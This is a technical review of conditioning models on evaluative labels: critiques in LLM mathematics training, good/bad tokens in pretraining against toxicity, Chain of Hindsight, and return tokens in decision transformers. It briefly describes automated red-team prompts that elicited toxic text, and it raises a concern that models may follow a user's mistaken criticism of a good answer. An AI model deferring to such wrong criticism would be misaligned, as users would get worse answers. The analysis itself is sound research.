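Wrong answers in the training data did little harm when the model was conditioned on positive critiques. On MATH500, the feedback-conditional policy scored 68.7% when each problem came with a randomly chosen positive critique, while a model that Luo and colleagues trained only on correct answers scored 69.2%. Theory predicts similar scores because filtering with a perfect evaluator and conditioning on its approval have the same optimum. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the filtered model's lead was slightly larger, at 30.4% against 28.8%, and the base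 model scored 27.0%. Luo and colleagues attribute this gap to noise from training on unfiltered data.

The critiques helped only as inputs. When Luo and colleagues trained the same base model to write critiques of given answers, a method called critique fine-tuning, its accuracy on MATH500 dropped to 27.0%. They blame the coarseness of the critiques, since the method normally relies on detailed ones.

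### Why the bad critique has the larger effect

The positive critique raised accuracy by 4.7 points over the base model's 63.8%, and the negative one lowered it by 46.7 points. Half of the training answers were wrong, but about 91% would have needed the positive label if these were the only two labels and the accuracies under them had to average 63.8%.

This is partly because the negative critique is extreme. Many wrong answers are clear and orderly, and presumably earned milder critiques. The balance between labels covers all the critiques in the data, so performance under the most negative critique can fall well below the average without an equally large gain under the most positive one. The training problems also differ from the test problems, because Luo and colleagues dropped every problem that the base model always or never solved.

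The positive result also falls well short of the optimum. With an evaluator that knows the right answer, a perfectly trained model would solve every problem the base model has any chance of solving when given "correct", and fail every problem the base model has any chance of failing when given "incorrect". The ideal accuracies are therefore probably close to 100% and 0%, and the trained model came much closer to the ideal for "incorrect" than to the ideal for "correct".

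The asymmetry probably arises because good answers are harder to recognise in advance than bad ones. The formula for the optimum weights each complete answer by the evaluator's verdict, but a language model must generate each word before the answer is complete. To satisfy a positive critique, it must distinguish sound reasoning from unsound reasoning as it writes, whereas almost any mistake satisfies a negative critique. If so, the asymmetry comes from the difficulty of mathematics and does not show that the model gives more weight to criticism than to praise.

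### Separating the verdict from the description

All six adjectives in the negative critique describe the manner of the solution, and the critique doesn't mention the final answer. The model responded with answers more than twice as long. The drop in accuracy may therefore be a by-product of the model writing rambling solutions.

Unfinished answers can explain only part of the fall. The evaluation cut off any answer that reached 8,192 tokens. If the table gives lengths in tokens, at most 18% of the answers under the negative critique can have reached that limit, because a larger share would have pushed the average above 1,442 even if the others were empty. Cut-off answers could therefore account for at most 18 of the 51 points. The rest must come from answers that were finished but wrong, although disorganized reasoning could still have caused the errors.

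The code critique helps to separate the effect of description from that of valence. It describes the answer as correct and clear, and its only criticisms are slight verbosity and superfluous code. Yet accuracy under it was 53.9%, lower than the base model's, while the share of answers with code rose to 74.3%. The model therefore followed the descriptive part of the critique much more reliably than the word "correct". Adding code on request is easier than getting the answer right. Accuracy may also have fallen because a model without access to a computer has to guess what its code would return.

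However, code cannot explain the result under the negative critique. More than half of the answers under that critique contained code, although the critique never mentions it, which suggests that answers with code tended to receive worse critiques in the training data. But the code critique produced even more code, and its accuracy was 37 points higher than the negative critique's. The neutral critique, which also calls the answer correct, produced somewhat longer answers than the positive one, and its accuracy was 7 points lower.

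The test does not separate the effect of the verdict from the effects of length and disorder. A critique that calls an answer wrong but clear and concise would help separate them. The instructions to GPT-5-nano include an example of this kind, so the training data probably contain many such critiques, but none of the four tested is one. If accuracy fell as far under such a critique as under the negative one, the verdict alone would be enough to explain the fall. If most of the fall disappeared, that part would be due to length and disorder.

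A wrong label can lower a model's performance even when the label expresses no judgement. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026) tests models that complete computer-aided design programs, which build three-dimensional shapes from written commands. Each program has a header describing the features the finished part should have. No header is better than another, but a model given the wrong one built towards the wrong description and so did worse than a model that had never trained with headers. A fall in accuracy after a swap therefore shows that the model relies on the label, but not that the label's valence matters.

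### Whether the model learned the response

Luo and colleagues tested whether a capable language model can follow a request for a bad answer without special training. The Instruct model's prompt included the sentence "Your answer should be expected to get the following critique", followed by one of the four critiques. Its accuracy stayed between 76.2% and 77.5% and was slightly higher with the negative critique than with the positive one.

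Luo and colleagues attribute this to the Instruct model's training, which they say used only verified good answers. The Instruct model also ignored the harmless parts of the critiques. None of its answers contained code, even when the critique mentioned code, and their average length varied only from 632 to 661. The model therefore seems to have treated the critiques as irrelevant, rather than resisting requests to do badly because it was trained to be helpful.

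The control makes it very likely that the trained model learned its response. However, the Instruct model had a different training history, and it received the critique inside a sentence instead of between special tokens. The base model, given the same critiques before any training on them, would be a closer comparison.

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) took 400 answers that a model had already written, added positive or negative feedback to the prompt, and measured how the probability of each token in the answers changed. Positive and negative feedback often moved the same tokens in the same direction. The overlap persisted when complete worked solutions, one correct and one incorrect, replaced the feedback. So part of an evaluation's effect comes from its being in the prompt at all, whether it is positive or negative. An experimenter who compares a negative critique only with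 an empty prompt would count this shared effect as a response to criticism. Comparing the negative critique with a positive one cancels the shared effect.

Tayal and colleagues see a risk that models that respond to critiques as strongly as the feedback-conditional policy does may learn to follow them indiscriminately, even when they are mistaken. In the test by Luo and colleagues, the model reads the critique before any answer exists, so the critique cannot yet be mistaken. The model then writes an answer that makes the critique true. The risk arises if the model does the same in conversations where a user wrongly criticises a good answer and asks for another.

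### Good and bad tokens in pretraining

Korbak and colleagues added evaluations much earlier in training, during pretraining, when a network with random weights first learns language. They compared ordinary next-token training with five objectives that use scores: conditional training, filtering, unlikelihood training, reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression. Advantage-weighted regression resembles reward-weighted regression but subtracts the model's predicted score at that point in the text.

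Korbak and colleagues trained networks with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2 model, on 3.32 billion tokens. For the toxicity experiment, the "good" and "bad" tokens depended on Detoxify, a classifier that estimated how likely each sentence was to be rude or abusive. They found that labelling sentences worked substantially better than labelling whole documents.

After training, each model wrote 4,096 short texts without a prompt, while the program blocked both label tokens. Detoxify then scored the texts. The average score was 0.0141 for ordinary training and about 13 times lower, 0.0011, for conditional training with the "good" token.

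Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression improved only slightly on ordinary training. This depends partly on the strength of the weighting, and may also indicate that an evaluation works better in the input than as a weight on the update. In the toxicity experiment, the reward was minus the probability of toxicity, so it lay between −1 and 0. Korbak and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$ for reward-weighted regression and chose 1, which best combined low toxicity with general ability. The weight $\exp(R/\beta)$ therefore ranged only from 1 for a harmless sentence to 0.37 for a certainly toxic one, which at the optimum can make toxic sentences at most 2.7 times rarer. Conditional training has no such limit, because a sentence that is always labeled "bad" has probability zero under "good".

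The published experiments sample only under "good". When a reader asked what happens under "bad", the authors replied that the models tend to write toxic text. They added that "bad" is not always bad, because they had labeled only about the safest 5% of sentences "good" and the remaining 95% "bad". They had not systematically compared the models' abilities under the two tokens, so it is unclear whether asking for toxic text would also make these models worse at other things, as the negative critique did in the mathematics experiment.

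### How the threshold shapes a swap

The 95% figure has a large effect on what a swap can do. Under the optimum derived from Bayes' rule,

$$\pi^*(y \mid \text{bad}) = \frac{\mu(y)\,p(\text{bad} \mid y)}{p(\text{bad})} \le \frac{\mu(y)}{p(\text{bad})},$$

because no probability exceeds one. If $p(\text{bad})$ is 0.95, the "bad" token can make a sentence at most about 5% more likely than it was in the training data. The "good" token, with a share of 0.05, can make a sentence up to 20 times more likely.

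The published scores allow a rough estimate of toxicity under "bad". Suppose that the model from ordinary training reproduces the toxicity of the data, and that the scores under the two tokens average out to it. The score under "bad" is then

$$\frac{0.0141 - 0.05 \times 0.0011}{0.95} \approx 0.0148.$$

An ideal model would therefore be about 13 times more toxic under "bad" than under "good", but barely more toxic than a model that had never seen either token. The reply sounds stronger than this. Without measurements, we cannot tell whether the real models are more toxic under "bad" than the ideal model would be, or whether the comparison in the reply was between "bad" and "good".

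A simpler case shows how much the threshold between "good" and "bad" matters. If 2% of all sentences are toxic and a perfect classifier ranks every sentence by toxicity, the developer can set the threshold anywhere in that ranking.

| Where the line falls | Toxic share under "good" | Toxic share under "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| The cleanest 5% get "good" | 0% | 2.1% |
| The cleaner half gets "good" | 0% | 4% |
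| All but the worst 5% get "good" | 0% | 40% |

The data, the classifier and the result under "good" are the same in each row, but the effect of the swap differs. The size of that effect therefore depends on the labelling scheme as well as the model, and two experiments are not comparable unless both report how often each label occurred.

Real classifiers make mistakes, so a strict threshold is useful for keeping doubtful sentences away from the "good" token. The toxicity experiment set the threshold at a score of 0.00056, so a sentence that Detoxify gave a one-in-a-thousand probability of being toxic was still labeled "bad". But "bad" then covers nearly all ordinary prose and means something closer to "not among the very cleanest", so a token's name can differ a good deal from what the token marks in the data.

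### What the favourable token does not control

The conditional models could also produce toxic text after the "good" token. Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, an earlier instruction-following model from OpenAI, write prompts meant to elicit such text. Over ten rounds, they showed it the most successful prompts so far and had it write new ones. They put the "good" token before every prompt to the conditional models and blocked those models from generating the "bad" token.

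The average toxicity of the answers rose from round to round with no clear plateau, although it was still up to ten times lower with conditional training than with ordinary training. This fits the idea that the token selects among behaviours, because the model conditions on the prompt as well as the token. If nearly every plausible continuation of a prompt is offensive, the "good" token can only favour the least offensive ones. A model that had lost the ability to write toxic text would not have become more toxic in this way, though such prompts could also work by putting the model in unfamiliar contexts where the token has less influence.

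The association between a token and its texts also takes a lot of training to form. In Korbak and colleagues' experiment on leaks of personal information, conditional training from the start scored 0.0013, where lower is better. The best of their objectives scored 0.0018 when they applied feedback only to the second half of training, and 0.0023 when they applied it only to the last tenth. The ideal policy would be the same in all three cases, so these differences reflect how quickly a network learns.

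For all of these scores, Detoxify both chose the labels and graded the outputs, so a model could learn to avoid what Detoxify detects and still write insults that it misses. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* measures this problem. Its headers came from a program that searches the written commands for certain features, and the experimenters first scored the results with the same program. When they then built the shapes and checked their geometry, roughly half of the apparent benefit of plain-text headers disappeared, as did all of the benefit of special-token headers.

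The main cause was that many programs did not run. With special-token headers, only 47.7% of the model's programs ran even when the header was correct, compared with 60.3% for a model trained without headers and 62.6% with text headers. The search program had counted features in commands that never produced a shape. The mathematics result is less vulnerable to this kind of error because accuracy depends on the final answer, not on GPT-5-nano's assessment of it.

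### Good and bad answers in one sequence

In *Chain of Hindsight*, Liu and colleagues train a model on a bad answer and a good one together. The pairs come from human preference data covering summaries of online posts, conversations with an assistant, and answers to questions. After the prompt, each answer follows its own label, and either the weaker or the stronger answer can come first, depending on the template. The idea is that a model can learn what separates the two labels more easily when both answers are present. Liu and colleagues keep the labels out of the loss because training on them would interfere with the model's writing at test time.

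The two answers in a sequence are often similar, so the model could lower its loss by copying most of the first answer into the second, learning little about the task. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues hid a random 0 to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. They also mixed in ordinary pretraining text to preserve the model's general abilities.

At test time, the user supplies only "Good", and the model writes a single answer. Seventy-five paid raters compared these answers with those of other models, most of which Liu and colleagues had trained on the same data. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each side won, averaged over the raters' criteria; the rest were ties.

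| Comparison model | Summaries: chain of hindsight | Summaries: comparison model | Dialogue: chain of hindsight | Dialogue: comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model without this training | 57.5% | 19.9% | 49.5% | 15.2% |
| Training on preferred answers only | 44.0% | 28.2% | 39.4% | 19.1% |
| Conditional training with one label per answer | 42.3% | 29.6% | 36.8% | 22.1% |
| Unlikelihood training on rejected answers | 61.7% | 21.4% | 56.0% | 13.9% |
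| RLHF | 45.3% | 30.8% | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The third row is the most relevant to evaluative tokens. Both models in it learned from good and bad answers labeled as such, so the labels can't explain the chain's lead of 13 to 15 points. The lead most plausibly comes from comparing two answers directly. In small models, the chain did slightly worse than ordinary training on preferred answers, and it did better only in larger models.

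Liu and colleagues also tested how much the natural-language labels contribute. They compared their default method, which uses phrases such as "a good summary is", with a simplified version that uses only a binary label. In their results table, raters preferred the default in 15.1% of cases and the simplified version in 10.6%, with 74.3% ties. The text gives 14.1% and 11.6%, but the difference is small in both. The simplified version also beat RLHF, by 42.4% to 32.1%, so the binary label provides most of the benefit.

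The phrases in this experiment contain hardly any description, so it does not separate valence from description. "A good summary is" names the task and calls the result good. Neither the positive nor the negative version indicates that a summary is too long or leaves out an important point, as a critique from GPT-5-nano might.

### The missing run with "Bad"

Liu and colleagues report no results from a model prompted with "Bad". According to an appendix, they used only simple positive labels at test time. In another appendix, they test control over the output but never ask for a worse summary. They ask first for a standard summary, then for an improved one, and then for a further improvement. The chain-of-hindsight model produced better summaries on the second and third requests, while the RLHF model did not.

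This is some evidence that the model responds to the meaning of "better". But the second and third requests also include an earlier summary, so a model that tends to add missing details whenever it has a draft would pass the same test.

A run with "Bad" would be informative because some templates train the model to write the weaker answer after an unfavourable label. Liu and colleagues describe the loss both as covering all answer tokens and as an average over the last answer in the sequence, but this holds under either description. If the labels act as conditioning information, "Bad" should produce worse summaries than "Good". If the summaries were equally good, the improvement would have to come from training on this kind of data in general rather than from the label.

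Three of the 24 templates listed in the appendix attach the labels the wrong way round, for instance by putting the preferred answer after "bad" and the rejected one after "good". These may be misprints, but if the program used them, they would weaken the link between label and quality. The effect would be greatest in dialogue, which has four templates of its own, two of them reversed. The preferred answer always comes first in those four, so a model could predict an answer's quality from its position but not from its label.

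### Graded labels and safety tags

Newer work applies the same idea to much larger models, though with less attention to swaps. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate training documents for style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency. They converted each document's overall score, from 1 to 5, into one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and put the label in front of the document. They then pretrained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture in which only the mathematics and code documents from one source had labels.

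With a suitable label at test time, the model averaged 48.7% over eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1% for a model trained in the ordinary way. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 50.2% and 35.8%. The ordinary model could use the same labels in its prompt, so the gain does not come from wording that would help any model. In related experiments, models trained with labels but tested without them scored close to ordinary models, which suggests that the label selects better answers rather than that the training makes the model better in general.

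Swapping labels is more informative with five quality levels than with two, because accuracy should rise steadily from "low" to "high". Cui and colleagues report that it did not for code. They suspect that their rating scheme, written for general text, treated conventionality as quality and gave high marks to tidy boilerplate. A model conditioned on "high" would then produce conventional code, whether or not that code solved the problem. The model would be following the label correctly, but the label would stand for conventionality. A user who wants working code might get better results with a lower label.

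*Safety Pretraining* (2025) trains a model with an unfavourable tag but never uses the tag to request unsafe text. It inserts the tag at random positions in text that a classifier considers unsafe, in a quantity equal to 5% of the text's length. Safe text carries no tag of any kind, so the absence of a tag serves as the favourable label. Removing the tag is therefore the same as using the model normally, and the equivalent of a token swap would be to add the tag to a prompt.

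*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes SafeBeam, a search procedure that keeps several possible continuations as the model writes and drops any after which the tag for unsafe text has become a likely next token. The model predicts the evaluation from the text, which is the reverse of conditional training. Bayes' rule connects the two, and discarding text that the model would tag resembles discarding answers that an evaluator rejects. But SafeBeam only needs the model to recognise unsafe text, so its success does not show what the model would write if a user supplied the tag.

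The same study varied when in pretraining the safety measures began. With ordinary sampling, the models were safest against attacks when the measures started midway. With SafeBeam, they were safest when the measures started at the beginning, perhaps because the model then had more examples to learn from about when the tag appears.

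## Return tokens in decision transformers

A decision transformer's evaluative token is a number, the return-to-go. An experimenter can therefore request many different returns, rather than only the two options a good/bad label allows, and compare each one with the return the agent then earns.

### What the network reads

Chen and colleagues write a recorded episode as the sequence

$$\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots, \qquad \hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'},$$

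where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the action, $r_t$ the reward and $\hat R_t$ the return-to-go. The network reads the last $K$ steps, or $3K$ tokens, and learns to predict each action from everything up to the state before it.

At test time the user's target takes the place of $\hat R_1$, and each reward reduces it:

$$\hat R_{t+1} = \hat R_t - r_t.$$

An agent with a target return of 100 that earns 3 on its first step receives a return token of 97 on its second. If it earns the full 100 before the episode ends, the token falls to zero and then, as it earns more, to negative values that may never have appeared in training.

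Many of the experiments use D4RL, a benchmark of recorded episodes from simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a "half-cheetah" and a four-legged ant. An expert policy scores 100. The "medium" data come from a single policy that scores about a third as high as the expert, and the "medium-replay" data come from an agent's training history up to that level. The "medium-expert" data combine medium and expert episodes in equal parts.

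Lowering the return-to-go as rewards arrive seems to matter little on the hopper. When Chen and colleagues moved all the reward to the last step, the return-to-go stayed at the target throughout the episode. Scores on the three hopper datasets fell from 107.6 to 107.3, from 67.6 to 60.7, and from 82.7 to 78.5.

### Sweeping the target

In a sweep, the experimenter runs one trained agent with many target returns. This is a graded token swap, because the weights and the task stay fixed while the evaluative token moves from favourable to unfavourable in small steps. A plot of achieved against target returns is a diagonal line if the agent earns exactly what the user requests, and a flat line if it ignores the target.

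Chen and colleagues varied the target return on Atari games and on robots trained with medium-replay data. Target and achieved returns correlated strongly on every task, and nearly matched in Pong and on the half-cheetah and the walker. In some games, such as Seaquest, the agent could exceed the best return in its training data when given a target above it. That best return was presumably low, because the agent's reported Seaquest score was 2.5 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100.

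This is what conditioning predicts. The agent could still behave in ways that earned little, and a low target selected those ways.

Chen and colleagues also trained the same network without return tokens, which shows what a high target adds to plain imitation. Training without them lowered the score from 267.5 to 138.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 85.2 in Pong. In Qbert the tokens made no clear difference (15.4 with, 17.3 without). The Breakout scores varied widely between training runs, but the gap is large.

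Where data were plentiful, imitating only the best 10% of the data worked about as well as the decision transformer. This filter averaged 56.7 over eight robot datasets, compared with 56.1 for the decision transformer and 39.5 for imitating everything. On Atari, where Chen and colleagues used 1% of the available recordings, the 10% filter scored only 28.5 in Breakout. The decision transformer probably learned skills from the weaker episodes that it also needed to reach high targets.

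### When the target has little effect

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) tested how closely agents matched their target returns. They chose seven evenly spaced targets covering most of the returns in each dataset and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. The table gives the average gap between target and achieved return for the decision transformer (DT) and their own design (RADT).

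| Robot | Medium-replay: DT | Medium-replay: RADT | Medium: DT | Medium: RADT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.2 | 3.5 | 37.3 | 26.3 |
| Half-cheetah | 7.2 | 1.8 | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Hopper | 12.2 | 4.4 | 16.3 | 6.5 |
| Walker | 8.1 | 4.0 | 23.6 | 10.8 |

An agent that ignored the target and always earned 50 would have an average gap of 28.6. With medium-replay data, which Chen and colleagues also used, the decision transformer did much better than this on the three robots from their study but only slightly better on the fourth, the ant. The ant's return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line and ended far below zero for every target, which means the agent kept collecting reward after it had reached its target.

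Tanaka and colleagues looked for the cause in the network's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines tokens. Each token has attention weights for itself and the tokens before it, and these weights add up to one. The network predicts the next action from a state token. In the first layer, most of that token's weight was on states and very little was on returns. Attention weights alone are weak evidence, because a token with a small weight can still have a large effect, but the agent's behaviour also suggests that returns had little influence.

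Their design keeps the returns in a separate sequence. One attention step is restricted to returns, and another uses each return to rescale the state and action from the same timestep. On the ant task with medium-replay data, this reduced the gap from 23.2 to 3.5. The data therefore contained a connection between returns and actions that the original network had failed to learn.

On the half-cheetah with medium data, the same design barely helped. The likely reason is that all the medium data come from one policy.

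### Why uniform data make the token useless

Let $h$ be everything the network reads apart from the return. With the log-probability loss that Chen and colleagues use for games, the most that reading the return can reduce the average loss is

$$I(a; \hat R \mid h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(a \mid h, \hat R)}{p(a \mid h)}\right],$$

the mutual information between action and return. If an expert always takes the same action in a given situation, $h$ already determines the action. The fraction is then always one, its logarithm is zero, and a network that ignores the return loses nothing. This remains true if the expert's returns vary, for instance because some starting positions are harder. The squared-error loss for robots leads to the same conclusion.

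A model trained on uniform expert play would therefore learn to ignore the token, and it would have no examples of poor play to imitate when given a low target. Medium data also come from one policy, though not a very good one. Across the four robots, the decision transformer's gap averaged 12.7 with medium-replay data and 28.5 with medium data, about the same as for an agent that always earns 50.

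The history of an episode can also make the token redundant. When Chen and colleagues let the network read only the current step, its Breakout score fell from 267.5 to 73.9. They suggest that a longer history helps the network identify which policy produced the episode. If so, the history also indicates how well the episode is likely to go, and the return token adds less information. An agent that has started well might then continue to play well despite a low target return.

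### Removing return tokens

*Decision ConvFormer* (2023) reports the effect of setting every return token to zero at test time on the hopper task with medium data. The decision transformer's performance fell slightly. The paper's own network, which replaces attention with filters over neighbouring tokens, lost more than 40% of its performance.

However, zero is also a valid return-to-go, which means the agent should earn nothing more. If the networks treat it as a number, the test swapped in a very low target instead of removing the token, and the second network's large drop may show that it was following that target. A cleaner test would give each episode a target drawn at random from the returns in the training data. Every input would still be familiar. If a model relies on the token, its return should fall to roughly the average in its training data, but it shouldn't change if the model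 ignores the token.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, removed only the earlier return tokens. Each earlier return-to-go equals the latest one plus the rewards received in between, so the earlier tokens add only information about past rewards. In the standard model of a decision problem, past observations and actions already contain everything relevant to the next action. Wang and colleagues accept that past rewards can help when they contain information that the observations don't.

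One study compared the original decision transformer with two alternatives. The first masks the earlier return tokens. The second is a new design that keeps all returns out of the transformer and uses the latest one to scale and shift the transformer's output just before the network predicts the action.

| Dataset | Original | Earlier returns masked | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 68.3 | 69.1 | 99.4 |
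| Hopper, medium-replay | 83.1 | 82.7 | 92.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 66.9 | 67.2 | 77.6 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 42.5 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 75.0 | 75.3 | 82.6 |

Masking the earlier return tokens gained only 0.3 points on average, which supports the claim that they are redundant. It gives less support to Wang and colleagues' further claim that these tokens harm performance by distracting the network's attention. Masking also removes them from attention, so it should have helped more if they were a distraction. The new network's improvement more likely comes from how the latest return enters it, at a point the network can't easily bypass.

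The new design gained 31.1 points on the hopper with medium data, but an average of only 4.7 on the other eight datasets. The convolutional network and the design by Tanaka and colleagues also scored above 90 on the hopper data, and all three give the return more influence over the action. Good behaviour must have been present in those data, and the original network's token selected it poorly. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because *Decision ConvFormer* reports the best result from six targets.

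### Targets beyond the data

Users often want an agent to perform better than its training data, so they request returns that the data don't contain. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared the decision transformer with RvS, a simple network that takes as input only the current state and the desired average reward per remaining step.

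On the walker task with medium-replay data, RvS performed well for target returns up to about the best in the data, but its performance collapsed at higher targets, while the decision transformer's stayed level. On the half-cheetah task with medium-replay data and the expert's return as the target, RvS scored −0.4 and the decision transformer scored 34.5.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the decision transformer was stable because its attention could ignore an unfamiliar return. To test this, they merged each return with its state into one token, so that the network could no longer attend to the state alone. The modified network followed the target return more closely than the original, but its performance dropped quickly once the target exceeded the returns in the data. Being able to attend to the state alone therefore kept the original network stable but made its returns harder to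 control.

Depending more on the return token doesn't always make a model worse at handling very high targets. The convolutional network in *Decision ConvFormer* depended more on the token than the decision transformer did, yet it handled very high targets better on the same hopper data.

Nguyen and colleagues repaired RvS in two ways. They gave high-return episodes more weight in training, which makes the return a learning signal as well as an input. They also took the top 5% of episodes, raised the stated returns above anything in the data, and trained the network to choose nearly the same actions as before, so that a target beyond the data produces behaviour close to the best in the data. Both changes together raised RvS's average score from 64.6 to 76.5 and its score in the half-cheetah example from −0.4 to 40.4.

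### Teaching the model that more is better

Ordinary conditional training gives a network no information that a return of 80 is better than one of 40. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, add this information with a Q-function, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow a given action.

During training, they add the same random constant $\delta$ to every return token in a stretch of an episode. The differences between neighbouring tokens still equal the rewards received, so only the target changes. They then compare the action $\hat a$ that the policy predicts with the original returns and the action $\hat a^{\delta}$ that it predicts with the shifted ones. If the shift was upward but the Q-function rates the new action lower, or the reverse, the loss grows by

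$$\left|\,Q(s,\hat a^{\delta}) - Q(s,\hat a)\,\right|.$$

Pairs in the right order add nothing to this term. The term removes the symmetry between labels in conditional training, so the evaluation now serves as both an input and a learning signal.

Yang and Zhang tested targets from the bottom to the top of the benchmark's range and measured the root-mean-square gap between target and achieved scores. The gap fell from 21.4 for the decision transformer to 9.0 on average across nine datasets, and from 29.2 to 12.4 on the half-cheetah with medium data.

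This measure mixes control with skill, because an agent can't hit targets beyond its ability. If the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, an agent that always scores 43, about the decision transformer's level on those half-cheetah data, has a gap of about 30. An agent that hits every target up to 43 and scores 43 on the rest still has a gap of about 25. The decision transformer's gap of 29.2 is close to that of an agent that ignores the target, which fits Yang and Zhang's observation that it barely responded to the target on the half-cheetah. Their own agent could reach about 65. Perfect control up to that level would leave a gap of about 12, so nearly all of that agent's remaining error comes from targets it couldn't reach.

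The half-cheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. The new agent ran faster under high targets and moved more cautiously under low ones. The return token therefore controlled its speed, and a low value didn't make the agent run badly.

Two other methods, QT and QCS, also train the policy with a Q-function, but push it towards highly rated actions regardless of the target. Their average gaps were 34.2 and 32.8, larger than that of the ordinary decision transformer. On the walker with medium-expert data, QT's gap was 63.7, larger than the gap of about 58 for an agent that scored 100 under every target. A strong learning signal can evidently outweigh the token's effect on the policy.

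### When a high return is luck

In all these tasks, chance has little effect on an action's return. Suppose instead that an agent chooses once between two actions. The safe action always gives a return of 4. The risky action gives 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, an average of 2. The training data contain both actions equally often.

| Target | Share of the data | Action the model takes | Average return |
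|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | Risky | 2 |
| 4 | 50% | Safe | 4 |
| 0 | 40% | Risky | 2 |

Only the risky action can return 10 or 0, so a perfectly trained model always takes it when given either number as a target. A user who wants the best average return has to set the target to 4. The token records an outcome, which depends on luck as well as on the merit of the action.

A token swap can leave behaviour unchanged even when the model uses the token perfectly, at least where luck affects the score. In this example, the model behaves identically with targets of 10 and 0 but differently with a target of 4. An experimenter who compared only 10 and 0 might wrongly conclude that the model ignores its token.

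Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, identify this as a general flaw in return-conditioned agents. They prove that, with unlimited data, such an agent can reliably achieve a goal only if conditioning on the goal does not change the odds of the environment's behaviour. The target of 10 does not meet this condition, because the risky action succeeds 20% of the time in reality but succeeded every time in the episodes that earned 10.

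Even with unlimited training data, an agent conditioned on return can choose actions that lose on average. In one task, the agent chooses among three actions, one of which always pays 1. Another loses 2.5 on average but sometimes pays 1, and it accounts for a third of the episodes with a return of 1. An agent asked for a return of 1 therefore takes this gamble a third of the time, and its average return is −0.17.

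### When asking for a high return works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give three conditions under which a return-conditioned agent comes close to its target. The target must occur in the data with at least some probability $\alpha$ from every starting state. The environment must be nearly deterministic, so that a given action leads to an unexpected reward or next state with probability at most $\epsilon$. And the target must decrease by exactly the reward received at each step, as the return-to-go does. The average shortfall over an episode of $H$ steps is then at most

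$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

In a deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is zero and so is the shortfall. Because $\epsilon$ is divided by $\alpha$, a little randomness increases the shortfall most when the requested return is rare, since a large share of the episodes that achieved it may have done so by luck.

Sometimes no target return works well. Suppose one action wins 90% of the time but appears in only 10% of episodes, while the other wins 10% of the time and appears in the remaining 90%. Each action then produces wins in 9% of all episodes, so an agent asked to win chooses each half the time. It wins 50% of its games, which is much better than the 18% in the data but far below the 90% it could achieve by always choosing the first action.

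Rare returns cause problems even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task in which the better first move leads to a situation that the data-collecting policy usually mishandled. An episode's return also reflects everything the policy did after the first move, so a good first move followed by bad ones can earn a low return. Among episodes with a return of 3, the worse first move is about 16 times as common as the better one. In episodes of $H$ steps, the better move is more common only when the return exceeds $H/2$, and collecting enough such episodes takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ attempts, or ten billion when $H$ is 20.

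For the same reason, these agents can't in general combine the good first half of one episode with the good second half of another. Conventional reinforcement-learning methods can, because they estimate the value of each step separately.

### Replacing the outcome with an average

Paster and colleagues keep the training method but change the labels. They sort episodes into groups with a training objective that rewards groupings that reveal the agent's actions and penalises groupings that help predict the environment's random events. They then label each episode with the average return of its group. In the example with two actions, all risky episodes would get the label 2 and all safe ones 4, so a higher target would again mean a better choice.

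They tested the method, called ESPER, on the gambling task and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to use the rightmost column 20% of the time, and some of the data came from a policy that always played there and won only if it wasn't blocked. In the sliding puzzle 2048, a player won by creating a tile of 128. The table shows the highest average return that any target produced, where 1 is the maximum.

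| Task | Decision transformer | ESPER |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The paper's text puts the return-conditioned agent at no more than 0.2 on Connect Four, so the size of ESPER's improvement is uncertain, though ESPER is ahead either way. ESPER also needs a good model of the environment, and its results can vary with how the grouping turns out.

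Wang and colleagues mention two other repairs that try to separate merit from luck. One separates the factors behind an outcome, and the other conditions on an action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's usual choice.

The 2048 result has not held up as well as the others. Wang and colleagues used the same data and found that an ordinary decision transformer won 93% of games, more than ESPER had. One possible reason is that their program always takes the most probable action. A game of 2048 returns either 1 or 0, so the chance of earning 1 is also the expected return. Asking for 1 therefore raises the probability of better moves relative to worse ones. Bad moves that won by luck still have some probability, but always taking the most probable move can avoid them. This would not help in the two-action example, where a target of 10 leaves only the risky action.

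## Whether the wording of the label matters

A decision transformer learns what its return token means entirely from its training episodes. A language model has been trained on huge numbers of sentences containing the words "correct" and "bad" before anyone uses them as labels. A worded label can therefore both mark which group an example belongs to and bring in what the model already associates with the word.

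Replacing the label words with meaningless strings removes their associations but keeps the answers grouped the same way. Labeling the good answers "incorrect" throughout training makes the word's associations conflict with the grouping. By the symmetry argument, neither change affects the ideal policy, so any difference in results must come from limited training and from what the network learned earlier.

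### Training agents on their failures

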